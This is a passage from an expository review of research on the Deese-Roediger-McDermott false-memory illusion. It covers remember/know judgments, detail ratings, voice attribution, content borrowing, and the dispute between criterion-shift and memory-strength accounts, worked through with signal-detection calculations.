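Roediger and McDermott's lures show why the correction matters. Without recall, students marked 38% of lures R and 34% K, which gives a familiarity estimate of .34 ÷ .62, or .55. After recall they marked 58% R and 23% K, which gives .23 ÷ .42, also .55. The raw know judgments fell by a third, but on this estimate familiarity did not change and only remembering increased. (These figures leave out any correction for words from unheard lists.)

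In their first experiment, Alvarez-Martinez and colleagues had 114 Spanish psychology students study 16 lists of six words. One group only read the words, another rated how pleasant each word was, and another checked each word for the letter E.

| Group | Lures called "old" | Recollection estimate, lures | Recollection estimate, studied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the words | 46% | .20 | .46 |
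| Rated pleasantness | 44% | .25 | .64 |
| Checked for the letter E | 41% | .11 | .27 |

The three groups called similar proportions of lures old, but the recollection estimate for lures was reliably higher in the group that had rated the words' pleasantness than in the group that had looked for a letter. Some of the letter group's "old" answers probably reflected general carelessness, since that group also accepted 20% of the lures from unstudied lists, compared with 9% in the pleasantness group. Still, thinking about the words' meaning increased both true and false recollection. Under fuzzy-trace theory, such thinking would strengthen the gist until people mistake familiarity for recollection. Under the activation-monitoring framework, it would give people more real detail about the studied words to attach to the lure by mistake.

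In all three groups, the recollection estimate for lures was less than half that for studied words. At Rice, remember judgments were nearly as common for lures (38%) as for studied words (41%), even without earlier recall. The Spanish lists had only six words each, compared with 15 at Rice, and the students read them on a screen instead of hearing them. The gap between false and true remembering therefore varies from study to study, as does the gap in confidence.

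## What details do people report, and where do the details come from?

Marking "sleep" as remembered does not show what details a person remembers about it. Norman and Schacter looked for these details in both of their experiments. In the first, half of the participants wrote a reason beside each answer, and in the second, all participants rated six kinds of detail.

The reasons people gave mostly concerned related words or their own thoughts. One person accepted the lure "needle", which nobody had said, and explained that it had come in the same list as "thread". Another accepted "thief" after remembering the word "stop" and a thought of screaming "stop thief". Nearly all the reasons for lures were like these. For studied words, people occasionally also described the moment of hearing the word. They wrote that "nice" had struck them as bland, that "nurse" came towards the end of its list,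 or that they remembered how "candy" sounded.

Such reasons were rare even for studied words, and Norman and Schacter thought the notes could only suggest a difference. They also found no difference between what young and older adults wrote, although the older adults were more prone to the illusion. They therefore replaced the notes with numerical ratings.

### Six ratings for each word

The rating method came from a 1988 experiment in which Marcia Johnson and her colleagues asked people about real and imagined events. People gave real events higher ratings for sensory detail and for place and time, but they rated imagined events as more intense and said they had thought about them more often. A lure is more like an imagined event, since the person at most thought of it while studying the list.

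In Norman and Schacter's version, participants who had called a word old answered six questions about it in random order, on a scale from 1 (no memory) to 7 (a vivid memory). Four questions were about hearing the word: its sound, its position in the list, the words immediately before or after it, and any reaction they had to it. The other two were about any associations they had made between it and other words they heard, and any specific thought they had had about it.

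Norman and Schacter analysed only the words people were sure they had studied. The average young adult had about 29 studied words and five lures in this group. Norman and Schacter left out one student who had accepted no lures.

| Average rating, "sure old" words only | Young adults, studied words | Young adults, lures | Older adults, studied words | Older adults, lures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.25 | 3.35 | 4.58 | 4.14 |
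| List position | 5.02 | 4.14 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
| Neighbouring words | 4.45 | 4.11 | 3.61 | 3.58 |
| Reaction | 5.18 | 4.61 | 4.94 | 4.59 |
| Association | 6.47 | 6.22 | 6.21 | 6.12 |
| Thought | 5.32 | 4.72 | 5.19 | 4.79 |

Young adults rated studied words higher than lures on all six questions. The difference was reliable for sound, list position, reaction and thought, but not for neighbouring words or association. Association was by far the strongest kind of detail for both studied words and lures.

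Every gap between studied words and lures was smaller among the older adults. The gaps for sound, list position and thought were still reliable, and the gap for reaction was nearly so. The gap for sound was 0.44 points, compared with 0.90 among the younger adults, and the gap for list position was 0.34, compared with 0.88. The age difference was reliable for list position and narrowly missed reliability for sound.

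Norman and Schacter connect this to earlier evidence that older people remember less perceptual and contextual detail. The ratings fit that explanation only loosely, because older adults gave higher sound ratings than young adults to both studied words and lures. The age difference was larger for lures, which narrowed the gap between the two kinds of word. But people may use a seven-point scale differently at 19 and at 67, so comparing raw ratings between the age groups is less reliable than comparing ratings within one group.

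The lure ratings are high for words that were never on the list. Young adults rated their memory of a lure's position in the list at 4.14, just above the middle of the scale.

The comparison is limited because 4 was the highest confidence rating available. Students may have pressed 4 for both "bed" and "sleep" even if they were more certain of "bed". If so, some of the extra detail for studied words may reflect that difference in certainty. But a general difference in strength would probably raise all six ratings together, and they did not rise equally. Association ratings, however, were so near the top of the scale that they had little room to differ.

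Reports of remembering neighbouring words did not reliably differ between true and false memories, although remembering a word's neighbour is a valid reason to respond "remember". Norman and Schacter suspect that people did not distinguish a word's immediate neighbours from other words on the same list, so "thread" could count as a neighbour of "needle".

### What happens when people have to look for detail

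Mather, Henkel and Johnson (1997), in *Evaluating characteristics of false memories*, compared a questionnaire of this kind with remember and know judgments. Their participants, like those in the other laboratory's study, reported less auditory detail and fewer remembered feelings and reactions for lures than for words they had heard.

The questionnaire also affected how often people accepted lures. When Mather and colleagues mixed words from different lists during study and had people rate details instead of making remember and know judgments, people falsely recognized lures reliably less often than they correctly recognized studied words. Mixing the lists probably contributed, since people generally have fewer false memories when related words are not presented together. Mather and colleagues concluded that both how people acquire false memories and how closely they examine them later can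 change the illusion.

It is unclear why rating details should help when writing reasons did not help Norman and Schacter's students. People who choose their own reason may choose the easiest one to find, which for a DRM list is a related word or thought. A questionnaire makes them look for the sound of the word and their reaction to it, and memories of lures are weakest in those details. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

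### Which speaker said the missing word?

Payne et al. (1996), in *MEMORY ILLUSIONS*, asked for more specific information than a rating of 4 for "sound" provides. Two people read out the study words, and participants who later recalled a lure were willing to say which of the two had spoken it. Their other answers also suggested that they experienced lures as very similar to the words they had actually heard.

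Someone who has to choose between two speakers might name one only because the question seems to call for an answer. Psychologists use the term demand characteristics for cues that suggest to participants what the experimenter wants. Lampinen et al. (1999), in *Source attributions and false memories*, reasoned that people who answer only to please the experimenter should have little confidence in their answer and readily change it. They compared lures, studied words and unrelated words that nobody had said.

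People named a speaker more often for lures than for unrelated words, and they were more confident in their answers for lures and less likely to change them. They were most confident in their answers for words they had actually heard, and least likely to change those. If people had named speakers only to please the experimenter, the results for lures and unrelated words should have been about the same.

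Other memory research offers mixed evidence on whether demand explains memory distortion. Laney et al. report that researchers who deliberately varied demand found no link between the two. They add, however, that experiments using the real-simulating design, in which some participants only pretend to have undergone the procedure, have mostly supported the demand explanation. If the pretenders can produce the same answers as the real participants, demand could have produced the real participants' answers too, but this doesn't show that it did.

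Lampinen et al. did not rule out another explanation, that people infer who said the word. A person who is sure that "sleep" was on a list, and remembers that the man read that list, can conclude that he said "sleep". They could be confident and reluctant to change their mind without remembering his voice saying the word.

In *Illusory recollection of voices* (2004), Roediger, McDermott and colleagues ran four experiments that help separate inference from other sources of detail. Participants heard words in two voices and later said which voice had spoken each word they recognised, or chose not to answer. In some experiments a single voice read each list, and in others the two voices shared each list. The test words were either written or spoken in one of the two voices.

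| How participants heard each list | Test words | Voice people often named for a lure |
|---|---|---|
| One voice throughout | Written | The voice that had read the list |
| Two voices mixed | Written | One of the two voices, although neither went with the list |
| One voice throughout | Spoken | The voice that had read the list, whichever voice spoke the test word |
| Two voices mixed | Spoken | The voice that spoke the test word |

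Inference can account for the experiments in which one voice read the whole list, but it does not easily account for the other two. When a man and a woman had each read half of the "sleep" list, nothing about the list implied that either of them had said "sleep", yet people still named one of them when they could have declined to name either.

With mixed lists and a spoken test, people often attributed the lure to the voice they had just heard. A detail in a false memory can therefore come from the test rather than the original list. People made the same mistake with studied words, but their answers for those words were fairly accurate when the test was written.

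In *Backward associative strength determines source attributions given to false memories*, Hicks and Hancock (2002) split each list between two speakers so that one speaker's half was more strongly associated with the lure. People who falsely recognised or recalled the lure tended to attribute it to that speaker. For example, if a man had read "bed", "rest" and "tired" while a woman read weaker associates, people would tend to say that the man had said "sleep".

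Hicks and Hancock concluded that people link the lure to a voice during study, not through a bias during retrieval. In their account, a strong associate activates the lure while the speaker's voice is still present, and that voice becomes attached to the lure. The pattern alone would also fit a retrieval account, because a person who sees "sleep" on a test is likely to think first of its strongest associates and the voice that read them.

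### Three sources that are hard to separate

Researchers have proposed three main sources for these details. The person may remember thinking of the lure while studying the list, may mistake the ease with which it comes to mind for a memory, or may attach details of the listed words to it.

Many well-established results do not help to choose between the three explanations. Dodson and Schacter (2002), in *The Cognitive Neuropsychology of False Memories*, describe an experiment in which people studied either 4 or 16 associates of a lure. They falsely recognised 41% of lures after 4 associates and 67% after 16, while their recognition of studied words hardly changed (58% and 61%). With more associates, people have more chances to think of the lure, the lure becomes easier to process, and there are more real details to borrow. Dewhurst, Knott and Howe point to similar findings, including more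 false memories when people study related words in a block and when they think about what the words have in common. All three explanations can also account for these findings.

### Remembering one's own thought

The activation-monitoring framework centres on a failure of source monitoring, in which people mistake their own thought of "sleep" for a word on the tape.

The framework, as Dodson and Schacter describe it, can explain more than a feeling of familiarity. A student who thinks of the lure "sleep" during the list may silently rehearse it along with the words from the tape. During rehearsal, the lure may acquire some of the features those words share, such as the quality of the speaker's voice. The student's memory of "sleep" then includes a real time and context.

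The lure ratings are partly consistent with this. Young adults reported quite strong memories of thoughts about the lures (an average of 4.72), and the written reasons for lures often mentioned thoughts too. Roediger and McDermott's finding that recall increased remember judgments also fits. But the young adults gave studied words an even higher thought rating (5.32), so memories of thoughts do not distinguish lures from studied words the way they distinguish imagined events from real ones.

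People can falsely recognize things they probably did not think of beforehand. Dodson and Schacter describe an experiment by Koutstaal and Schacter in which people studied many pictures from categories such as shoes and cars, and later often accepted new pictures from the same categories. People looking at a series of shoes are very unlikely to have imagined the particular new shoe that appeared on the test. The experiment is weaker evidence about detailed false memories, and a single obvious word like "sleep" is much easier to think of than a particular shoe.

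### Taking ease for memory

People often have to judge where a thought came from, and one clue is how easily it came to mind. After a list about beds and snoring, the word "sleep" comes to mind easily. A person who does not notice that the list caused this may assume they heard the word. An image of someone saying "sleep" may come just as easily and be mistaken for a memory for the same reason. This can happen even if the person did not think of "sleep" during the list, because the ease can arise during the test.

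*Conceptual fluency* is ease in processing a word's meaning. *Two Mechanisms of Constructive Recollection* reviews evidence from outside the DRM task that this fluency can create false recollection. In one experiment, people who had only imagined an item, such as a shirt, were more likely to claim wrongly that they had seen a picture of it if they had processed a related item, such as "pants". People who read a misleading account of an event also often claim to recollect specific features of things the account only suggested.

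According to the review itself, the picture experiment supports the hypothesis only to the extent that people's errors reflected false recollections. People might instead have guessed they had seen a shirt because one seemed likely. If they had seen a picture of pants, they could also have borrowed features from that picture.

Ease of processing does not always produce a feeling of remembering, since Rajaram's masked flashes raised only "know" judgments. Those flashes should have made a word easier to see, whereas a DRM list makes the lure's meaning easier to think about. The fluency explanation therefore works only if these two kinds of ease have different effects, or if people add imagined details to a memory once it seems familiar.

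This explanation also accounts poorly for some details. Ease might make a person believe that somebody said "sleep", but it does not explain why they attribute the word to the man who read its strongest associates. It better explains the experiment in which people attributed words to the voice on the test, because they were hearing that voice when the word felt familiar.

### Borrowing details from studied words

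A student may accurately remember the speaker's voice rising slightly on "slumber", or picturing their own bedroom on hearing "pillow". If that detail comes to mind when "sleep" appears on the test, the student may take it as evidence that they heard "sleep". Lampinen and his colleagues call this attribution of a real detail to the wrong word *content borrowing*.

Lampinen, Meier and colleagues (2005), in *Compelling Untruths*, looked for borrowing directly. In two experiments, people thought aloud while studying the lists and again while taking the test, so the researchers could compare what someone reported about a lure with what that person had said while studying the real words. They found evidence of borrowing for more than half of the false remember judgments.

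Comparing the details people report at test with what they said during study gets closer to the source of those details than a rating can, but a match has more than one possible cause. Someone might mention their grandmother's house on hearing "blanket" and again on seeing "sleep". They may have transferred the earlier thought to the wrong word. Or "sleep" may have made them think of the house afresh, because the same person tends to have the same associations, and they mistook this new thought for an old one, as the fluency explanation proposes.

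A borrowed detail may help convince someone that they heard the lure, or they may find it only after deciding that they did, as a reason to give the experimenter. Thinking aloud could also have made people's thoughts during the list more memorable than usual, and so easier to borrow. The researchers found no sign of borrowing in perhaps nearly half of the false remember judgments, though some of those may involve borrowed details that nobody had spoken aloud.

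Other evidence fits borrowing well. Norman and Schacter noted that people claimed considerable sensory and contextual detail for lures. They suggested that people were mistakenly attaching details from studied words, and cited Mather and colleagues as support. Hicks and Hancock's study is probably the clearest example, because the speaker people attached to the lure depended on who had read its closest associates.

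A brain-imaging study by Schacter, Reiman and colleagues, which Norman and Schacter describe, gives this explanation some indirect support. It tracked blood flow during recognition. Structures deep in the temporal lobe, which people need for forming new memories, were active for both studied words and lures. Regions near the border of the temporal and parietal lobes, which other researchers had linked to processing and rehearsing sounds, were more active when people recognised words they had really heard. The ratings show roughly the same pattern, with studied words and lures similar in remembered associations but different in remembered sound.

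Dodson and Schacter also report that people with amnesia recognised fewer studied words and fewer lures than other people did. If a false memory depended only on knowing that "bed" and "pillow" go with "sleep", amnesia should have had little effect on it, because these patients usually keep their language abilities. They seem to need some memory of the list to misremember it. That memory could include details of the studied words that they then attach to the lure, but it could equally be a memory of the list's theme.

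### Recent attempts to combine the explanations

The three sources are compatible. A student might think of "sleep" during the list, find the word easy to process when it appears on the test, and then mistakenly remember it in the voice that said "snore". Recent theoretical work mostly concerns how such processes combine and how to measure them separately.

*Two Mechanisms of Constructive Recollection* proposes two mechanisms, conceptual fluency and *perceptual recombination*, in which people combine perceptual features from different real experiences. Doss, Picart and Gallo (2019) later investigated both with neutral and emotional material in *Creating emotional false recollections*, and still described them as hypothetical. In Thakral's (2024) broader view of memory, people imagine future events by flexibly recombining elements of past ones, and the same process can lead to memory errors.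 This gives a reason why people would have a memory system that lets details move between events, but it does not predict which detail will end up with which word.

*Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, published in February 2026, combines the DRM task with two other kinds of memory test in which people must reject items similar to those they studied. Like conjoint recognition, the theory separates false recollection of a lure, false familiarity, and recollection rejection, in which a remembered detail shows that the lure was not studied.

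In one of the other tests, people study singular and plural words. If someone studied "frog" and then sees "frogs", remembering "frog" lets them reject "frogs". DRM lists rarely allow this, because remembering "pillow" gives no reason to reject the lure "sleep" when both could have been on the list. To reject the lure, the person has to remember that it was missing, perhaps because they noticed its absence at the time. Most of the details they can retrieve from a DRM list therefore seem to support the lure. This would help explain why Liu and Brainerd's estimates of rejection by recollection were often close to zero.

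The theory's method of measurement needs only confidence ratings. Its central assumption is that false recollection leads to the highest "old" rating and recollection rejection to the highest "new" rating, while familiarity spreads answers across the scale. Researchers can then estimate how often each process occurs by comparing ratings for lures with ratings for new words. Because participants do not report what they recollected, the method cannot distinguish a borrowed voice from a remembered thought. Norman and Schacter's ratings provide this kind of information, and the two methods could be used together.

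### How much one detailed report can reveal

According to University of Arkansas' *True or False?*, an account of Lampinen's research, people check their own memories by considering, among other things, the amount of detail, the accompanying thoughts and emotions, and the context. Checking for detail is reasonable, since ratings show that true memories of words contain more detail on average than false ones. The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much this check helps with a particular word.

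Young adults' sound ratings were 0.90 points higher for words they heard than for lures. The standard errors imply that students' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, considerably more than the gap, so a rating of 4 could be typical of heard words for one person and of lures for another. Comparing ratings within the same person helps, but the results still imply that, if the gaps were normally distributed, about one student in five would on average rate lures at least as high as heard words.

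Suppose a test contained equal numbers of studied words and lures, and people called them "sure old" as often as Norman and Schacter's participants did. Suppose also that the ratings for single words were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, a figure we have to assume because Norman and Schacter did not report it. The share of "sure old" words that had actually been studied would then be roughly as follows.

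| What the person reports | Young adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure old", before any question about sound | 67% | 52% |
| "Sure old", with a sound rating of 6 | 77% | 56% |
| "Sure old", with a sound rating of 1 | 52% | 43% |

A vivid memory of the sound makes it more likely that a young adult heard the word, but almost a quarter of such reports would still be about lures. If they remembered nothing of the sound, they would be about as likely to have heard the word as not. For older adults, even a vivid memory of the sound makes it only slightly more likely than not that they heard the word. A standard deviation of 1.5 is about the smallest that fits the variation between people. It would widen the gap for young adults, whose chance of having heard the word would be 83% with a vivid memory of the sound and 39% with none.

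Using all six ratings would do somewhat better than using sound alone. The improvement is hard to estimate because people who vividly remember a word's sound probably tend to rate its position and their reaction to it highly too, so the ratings are not independent. Association, the detail people reported most strongly, would add very little.

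## Are these false memories or a looser standard for words that fit the list?

Most explanations of the DRM illusion assume that people have some memory connected with "sleep", such as a thought they had during the list or a detail that belongs to "snore". Miller and Wolford (1999), in *The Role of Criterion Shift in False Memory*, proposed that most of these errors occur because people accept "sleep" on weaker evidence than they would want for a word that fit none of the lists they heard.

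The two-cut-off account of remember judgments comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people remember from how readily they say "old". In this theory, the memory strengths of the words a person heard and the words they didn't hear form two overlapping bell curves, with a higher average for the heard words. The person sets a cut-off and answers "old" to every word above it.

Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in units of spread, and the criterion is where the person sets the bar. Lowering the bar produces more hits and more false alarms without making the person's memory better or worse.

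Miller and Wolford illustrated the effect of a looser standard with two imaginary groups who study the same unrelated words. Researchers tell the first group to say "old" only when quite sure, and it has 52% hits and 5% false alarms. They tell the second group to say "old" if there is any chance they saw the word, and it has 90% hits and 50% false alarms. The second group makes false alarms about as often as the first group makes hits, but most researchers would not say that it has false memories.

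In the usual DRM task, participants never hear the critical word, so researchers have a false-alarm rate for it but no hit rate. Without both, they can't calculate sensitivity or criterion for that word.

### Adding lists that include the missing word

Miller and Wolford repeated Roediger and McDermott's second experiment and added lists that contained the critical word, so that they could measure its hit rate. Twenty-four Dartmouth undergraduates each heard 14 lists of 15 words. Four were ordinary DRM lists. In eight others, the critical word replaced the first or tenth word, so a student might hear "sleep" along with "rest", "awake" and "tired". The other two lists contained unrelated words. The students then judged 72 words, half of which they had heard, and marked each "old" answer as remembered or known.

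| Type of word | Heard, called "old" | Not heard, called "old" | Heard, judged remembered | Not heard, judged remembered | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | .97 | .81 | .80 | .44 | 1.37 | −1.19 |
| Related | .88 | .36 | .72 | .14 | 1.63 | −0.35 |
| Unrelated | .60 | .11 | .44 | .03 | 1.34 | 0.42 |

The last two columns come from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

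- sensitivity = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × (z(*H*) − *s* × z(*F*))
- criterion = −(*s* / (1 + *s*)) × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. Miller and Wolford plotted z(*H*) against z(*F*) for the three types of word and fitted a line with a slope of .76. The slope *s* is the spread of strengths among unheard words divided by the spread among heard words.

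For critical words, z(.97) is 1.881 and z(.81) is 0.878. Sensitivity is 1.126 × (1.881 − .76 × 0.878), or 1.37, and the criterion is −0.432 × (1.881 + 0.878), or −1.19. A criterion of zero means the bar is where the two curves cross. A negative value means the person is lenient, and a positive value means they are strict.

Sensitivity was similar for all three types of word, but the criterion for critical words was more than one and a half standard units below the criterion for unrelated words. Miller and Wolford concluded that the high false-alarm rate for critical words came from a shift to a lax criterion. In their second experiment, 19 students rated their confidence on a six-point scale, and the pattern was the same. Sensitivity was 1.08 for critical words, 1.46 for related words and 1.12 for unrelated words, and the criteria were −1.19, −0.41 and 0.06, respectively.

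The sensitivity figure for critical words depends heavily on a few answers, because students accepted nearly all the critical words they heard. Their hit rate of .97 corresponds to about six misses in 192 answers. Four more misses would have lowered sensitivity to about 1.10, and four fewer would have raised it to about 1.87.

### The case for a lower bar

Miller and Wolford suggested that people work out the structure of the lists during the experiment. Their students made casual remarks showing that they had noticed how closely related the words were. A student who sees "sleep" on the test may recognise that it fits a theme and so need less evidence to call it old. This would affect critical words most, since the researchers built each list around one of them.

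Miller and Wolford found further support in the recall data. Some students recalled an ordinary DRM list before they had heard any list that included its critical word, and they falsely recalled the lure 68% of the time. Once they had heard a critical word on some list, the rate for later lists fell to 32%. Miller and Wolford thought that hearing a critical word showed students how strong such a word can be, so the students set a stricter standard for the others. Practice might explain the drop, since the 68% came from the first list and the 32% from the second and third, but recall of the related words hardly changed across those lists (71%, 67% and 68%).

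The looser-standard argument requires people to apply a standard in recall as well as in recognition. Miller and Wolford assumed that people trying to recall a list think of possible words and then check each one. "Sleep" comes to mind very easily after its 15 closest associates, so people who check leniently would often report it.

A looser standard for words that fit a theme is also sensible on most DRM tests. On the test in Roediger and McDermott's second experiment, a student who remembered only the 16 themes and called every word that fit one of them "old" would have been wrong about the 16 lures and right about the other 80 words. The real students got about 66 of the 96 words right on average. People who use this rule will accept nearly every lure without remembering any individual word.

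There is some evidence that people use such a rule. *Strategic responding in false recognition tasks and the role of reasoning* describes two experiments in which people sometimes based their answers on how related a word was to the lists, when they believed this would help them tell old words from new. False recognition rose when the experimenters told them the themes. But naming the themes might also have strengthened people's memory of what the lists were about, so the rise may not come from reasoning alone.

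### Why a stronger memory fits the same numbers

Wixted and Stretch (2000) argued in *The Case Against a Criterion-Shift Account of False Memory* that Miller and Wolford had refuted a claim nobody had made. Miller and Wolford showed that people respond differently to "sleep" when they have heard it than when they have not. Roediger and McDermott had claimed only that people could not tell an unheard "sleep" from a heard "bed".

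Wixted and Stretch turned that claim into a simple model. In the model, people apply the same standard to every word, and a word's strength is the sum of what it gains from being on the tape and what it gains from its associates on the list. An unheard "sleep" gains nothing from the tape, but it gains more from its associates than any other word, so it can be as strong as "bed", which the student heard. "Sleep" would be stronger still if the student had heard it.

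The stronger-memory account predicts the same responses as the lower-bar account. Suppose every strength curve has a spread of 1 and hearing a word adds 1.2 to its strength. The stronger-memory account keeps the bar at 0.7 and lets unheard words differ in average strength, while the lower-bar account sets the average strength of all unheard words to 0 and moves the bar.

| Type of word | Stronger memory: average strength of unheard words (bar at 0.7) | Lower bar: position of the bar (unheard words at 0) | False alarms, both accounts | Hits, both accounts | False alarms, Miller and Wolford's second experiment | Hits, Miller and Wolford's second experiment |
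|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.7 | .24 | .69 | .22 | .67 |
| Related | 0.5 | 0.2 | .42 | .84 | .42 | .86 |
| Critical | 1.5 | −0.8 | .79 | .98 | .78 | .96 |

In both accounts, the bar for an unheard critical word is 0.8 below the average strength, and 79% of a bell curve is above that point. Only the distance between the bar and the curve affects the answers, so moving the curve up by 1.5 or the bar down by 1.5 gives the same hit rates and false-alarm rates, and the same result for anything calculated from them. The criterion formula measures the bar relative to the two curves, so it can't show whether the bar or a curve moved.

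A reviewer had suggested this possibility to Miller and Wolford, who thought that equal sensitivity across the three types of word would be a coincidence if the curves had moved. But both accounts depend on the assumption that hearing a word adds the same amount of strength whatever the word is. Wixted and Stretch also pointed out that the measured criterion for critical words would have looked lenient (−0.76) even if hearing them had made no difference and the hit rate had equalled the false-alarm rate of .81.

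They doubted the recall evidence too. Miller and Wolford had pooled the two experiments and reported no statistical test of the fall from 68% to 32%. A fall is also odd under Miller and Wolford's theory. If people accept "sleep" because they suspect that such words are on the lists, finding one there should strengthen that suspicion and make them more lenient.

Wixted and Stretch concluded that the new data did not support the lower-bar account and that other evidence weighed against it, but they did not claim that Miller and Wolford were definitely wrong. They also noted that Wickens and Hirshman, in another comment published in 2000, had fitted a model of this kind to real data instead of using invented strengths.

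### Do people change the bar from one word to the next?

The answers alone cannot separate the two accounts, so researchers have asked whether people could plausibly move the bar as the lower-bar account requires. The words on Miller and Wolford's test were in random order, and Wixted and Stretch estimated that a student with a separate bar for each type of word would have had to switch bars more than 40 times in a few minutes.

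In experiments published in 1998, Stretch and Wixted had already tested whether people apply different standards to different words on the same test. Participants studied red words five times each and blue words once each, then took a test that mixed new red and blue words with the studied ones. They knew the red words had been easier to learn, so it would have made sense to demand more evidence for a red word. Anyone who did so would make fewer false alarms to new red words than to new blue ones.

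False-alarm rates were nearly identical for red and blue words, at .20 and .18 in one experiment and .13 and .15 in the other, so people had apparently applied the same standard to both colours. The measured criterion still differed (−0.03 for red and 0.36 for blue in the first of these experiments) because hit rates were much higher for red words. When people studied all the words on one list three times and all the words on another list once, they did become stricter after the list they had studied three times. They seem willing to set a standard for a whole test but reluctant to keep adjusting it.

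Wixted and Stretch accepted that people might change their standard for accepting a word based on its theme, even though they would not do so based on colour. Starns, Hicks and Marsh tested this directly in three experiments in *Repetition effects in associative false recognition*. People accept fewer lures after studying the lists several times. This might be because they become stricter about themes they know well, or because they notice during study that "sleep" is missing and therefore reject it on the test. The paper's subtitle describes theme-based criterion shifts as "the exception, not the rule".

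In *The Strategic Nature of False Recognition in the DRM Paradigm* (2011), Miller, Guerin and Wolford later proposed a less demanding version of the theory, in which people use only two standards, a low one for words that seem to fit a theme they studied and a high one for words that do not. This version doesn't require people to make the fine distinction between "needle" and "thimble" that Wixted and Stretch had found implausible.

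But two standards, a looser one for words that fit a theme and a stricter one for other words, do not easily account for the first experiment's results. Critical and related words that fit a theme would share the looser standard, so people must often miss the fit of related words for those words to have a lower false-alarm rate. People would have to notice the fit for about 36% of unheard related words to produce their false-alarm rate of .36, given rates of .11 for unrelated words and .81 for critical words. The same reasoning gives about 76% for heard related words, which had a hit rate of .88. The theory works only if hearing a word makes people about twice as likely to see that it fits, or if related and critical words also differ in strength.

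Heit, Brockdorff and Lamberts (2004), in *Strategic Processes in False Recognition Memory*, made people answer at a tone that sounded between 200 and 1,100 milliseconds after each test word appeared. At the earliest tone, people said "old" to lures and studied words almost equally often. With more time, they accepted more studied words and fewer lures. If people accepted lures by reasoning that the words fitted a theme, one would expect the illusion to take time to develop. Heit and colleagues concluded that it arises automatically and that slower, deliberate thinking partly corrects it.

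Experiments that showed each study word for only 20 milliseconds suggest the same thing. In those described by Dodson, Koutstaal and Schacter (2000) in *Escape from illusion*, people could not tell the studied words from unrelated new ones, but they still falsely recognised the lures. It is hard to see how they could have deliberately worked out the themes from words they could not recognise, though they may have had a vague sense of what the lists were about.

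### What warnings show

If people accept the lure "sleep" because their criterion is lenient, warning them about such lures should make them stricter. Roediger and McDermott (1999), in *False alarms about false memories*, replied to Miller and Wolford that false recognition stays high even when fully informed people try to use a very strict criterion. They added that some procedural changes affect true and false memories in opposite directions, which a single shift in criterion cannot easily produce. For example, over McDermott's five rounds of study and recall, false recall of the lure fell from 57% to 32% while recall of the studied words rose from 40% to nearly 80%.

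Other experiments with warnings gave similar results. In *Associative false recognition occurs without strategic criterion shifts*, Gallo, Roediger and McDermott (2001) told three of their four groups to avoid falsely recognising the critical words, and warned one of those groups before it studied the lists. They concluded that false recognition does not depend on a deliberate change of criterion. Dodson and colleagues report that a general warning at test did not reduce false recognition. A warning before study did not eliminate false recognition even when people heard a single list and judged one word immediately afterwards.

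Heit and colleagues warned half of their 40 students that each group of associated words had a common word missing, giving the example of "king" for queen, crown and palace. The warned students said "old" less often to every type of word, including unrelated new ones, but they were no better than the others at telling studied words from lures. The warning made students stricter across the whole test, and the illusion remained.

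Miller and colleagues thought such warnings fail because they ask people to spot critical lures, which people can't reliably do. They instead told people not to say "old" to any word that seemed related to a study list. *Investigating a bias account of emotional false memories using a criterion warning* (Cooper, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reports that this reduced false alarms to lures from 77% to 46%. Cooper and colleagues used the same kind of warning in an experiment with 180 people, and it reduced false recognition of both neutral and emotionally negative lures.

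The fall from 77% to 46% shows that people can raise their standard by about 0.84 standard deviations when someone tells them how. This is evidence that they can apply a standard to words that fit a theme, but it does not show that their standard was low to begin with. In the stronger-memory account, an unwarned person could use the same standard for every word, and the warning could lead them to set a higher one for lures that really are strong.

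The remaining 46% is more informative. In Miller and Wolford's own experiments, students accepted only 11% and 22% of the unrelated words they had not heard. If lures had no more strength than unrelated words, people who had just been told to be careful with related words must still have judged them by a much looser standard than unrelated ones. They may have done so because they ignored the instruction or followed it only in part. Otherwise, the lures must have some extra strength.

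### Making people choose between two words

Another approach is to remove the need for a standard. Researchers show two words, such as "bed" and "sleep", and ask which one was on the list, so the person only has to pick the one that seems stronger in memory. Jou, Escamilla and colleagues (2018), in *The role of decision criterion in the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) false recognition memory*, found that this greatly reduced false recognition without any warning. When people still saw two words but no longer had to choose exactly one, false recognition rose to the hit rate for studied words. Jou and colleagues took this as evidence that the criterion contributes to the illusion. Cooper and colleagues also found less false recognition in a forced-choice test.

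Part of this reduction would occur under either account. In the table above, the stronger-memory account gives a heard related word an average strength of 1.7 and an unheard critical word 1.5. People would then choose the critical word about 44% of the time, compared with 79% when they judge it alone. In the lower-bar account, the strengths are 1.2 and 0, and people would choose the critical word about 20% of the time. A fall in false recognition is therefore evidence for a lower bar only if the rate drops well below what the stronger-memory account gives for the lists in question, which is about 44% in this example.

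Forced choice also doesn't rule out every strategy. People could still choose "sleep" over "yawn" because they believe the most typical word of a theme was probably on the list.

Cooper and colleagues report Miller's view that associative memory and decision processes can both contribute to the illusion. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. Extra memory strength explains why people still make the error after a warning, and make it within a fraction of a second, and a looser standard explains why an instruction about related words reduces the errors so much. How much each contributes is still in dispute. In a recent conference talk, Ostrovsky and Donkin described the same two explanations, false memory and reasoning from the categories on the list, and presented three new experiments on the question.

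### What each account implies for confidence and remembering

Confidence ratings require several bars, one for each step on the scale. In the stronger-memory account, a lure can pass the highest bar just as a studied word can. Suppose the bar for "sure old" is 1.7 in the example above. Lures with an average strength of 1.5 would pass it 42% of the time. Lures with an average strength of 0 would pass it only 4% of the time, even if people had lowered the bar for a plain "old" answer.

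The students in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment rated 58% of the lures "sure old", so a lower bar for "old" answers is not enough to explain the result. People would also have to lower the bar for "sure old". Miller and Wolford thought they could, since each bar might depend on the type of word. In the example, a "sure old" bar at 0.2 would restore the 42%.

The two accounts then explain the same ratings differently. In the stronger-memory account, a person who is sure of "sleep" has a memory that feels like the memory of a word they heard, and they are mistaken about where it came from. In the lower-bar account, their certainty comes partly from an inference about which words the list probably contained. Someone who learns that the most obvious word is always missing could correct that inference more easily than a memory that seems real.

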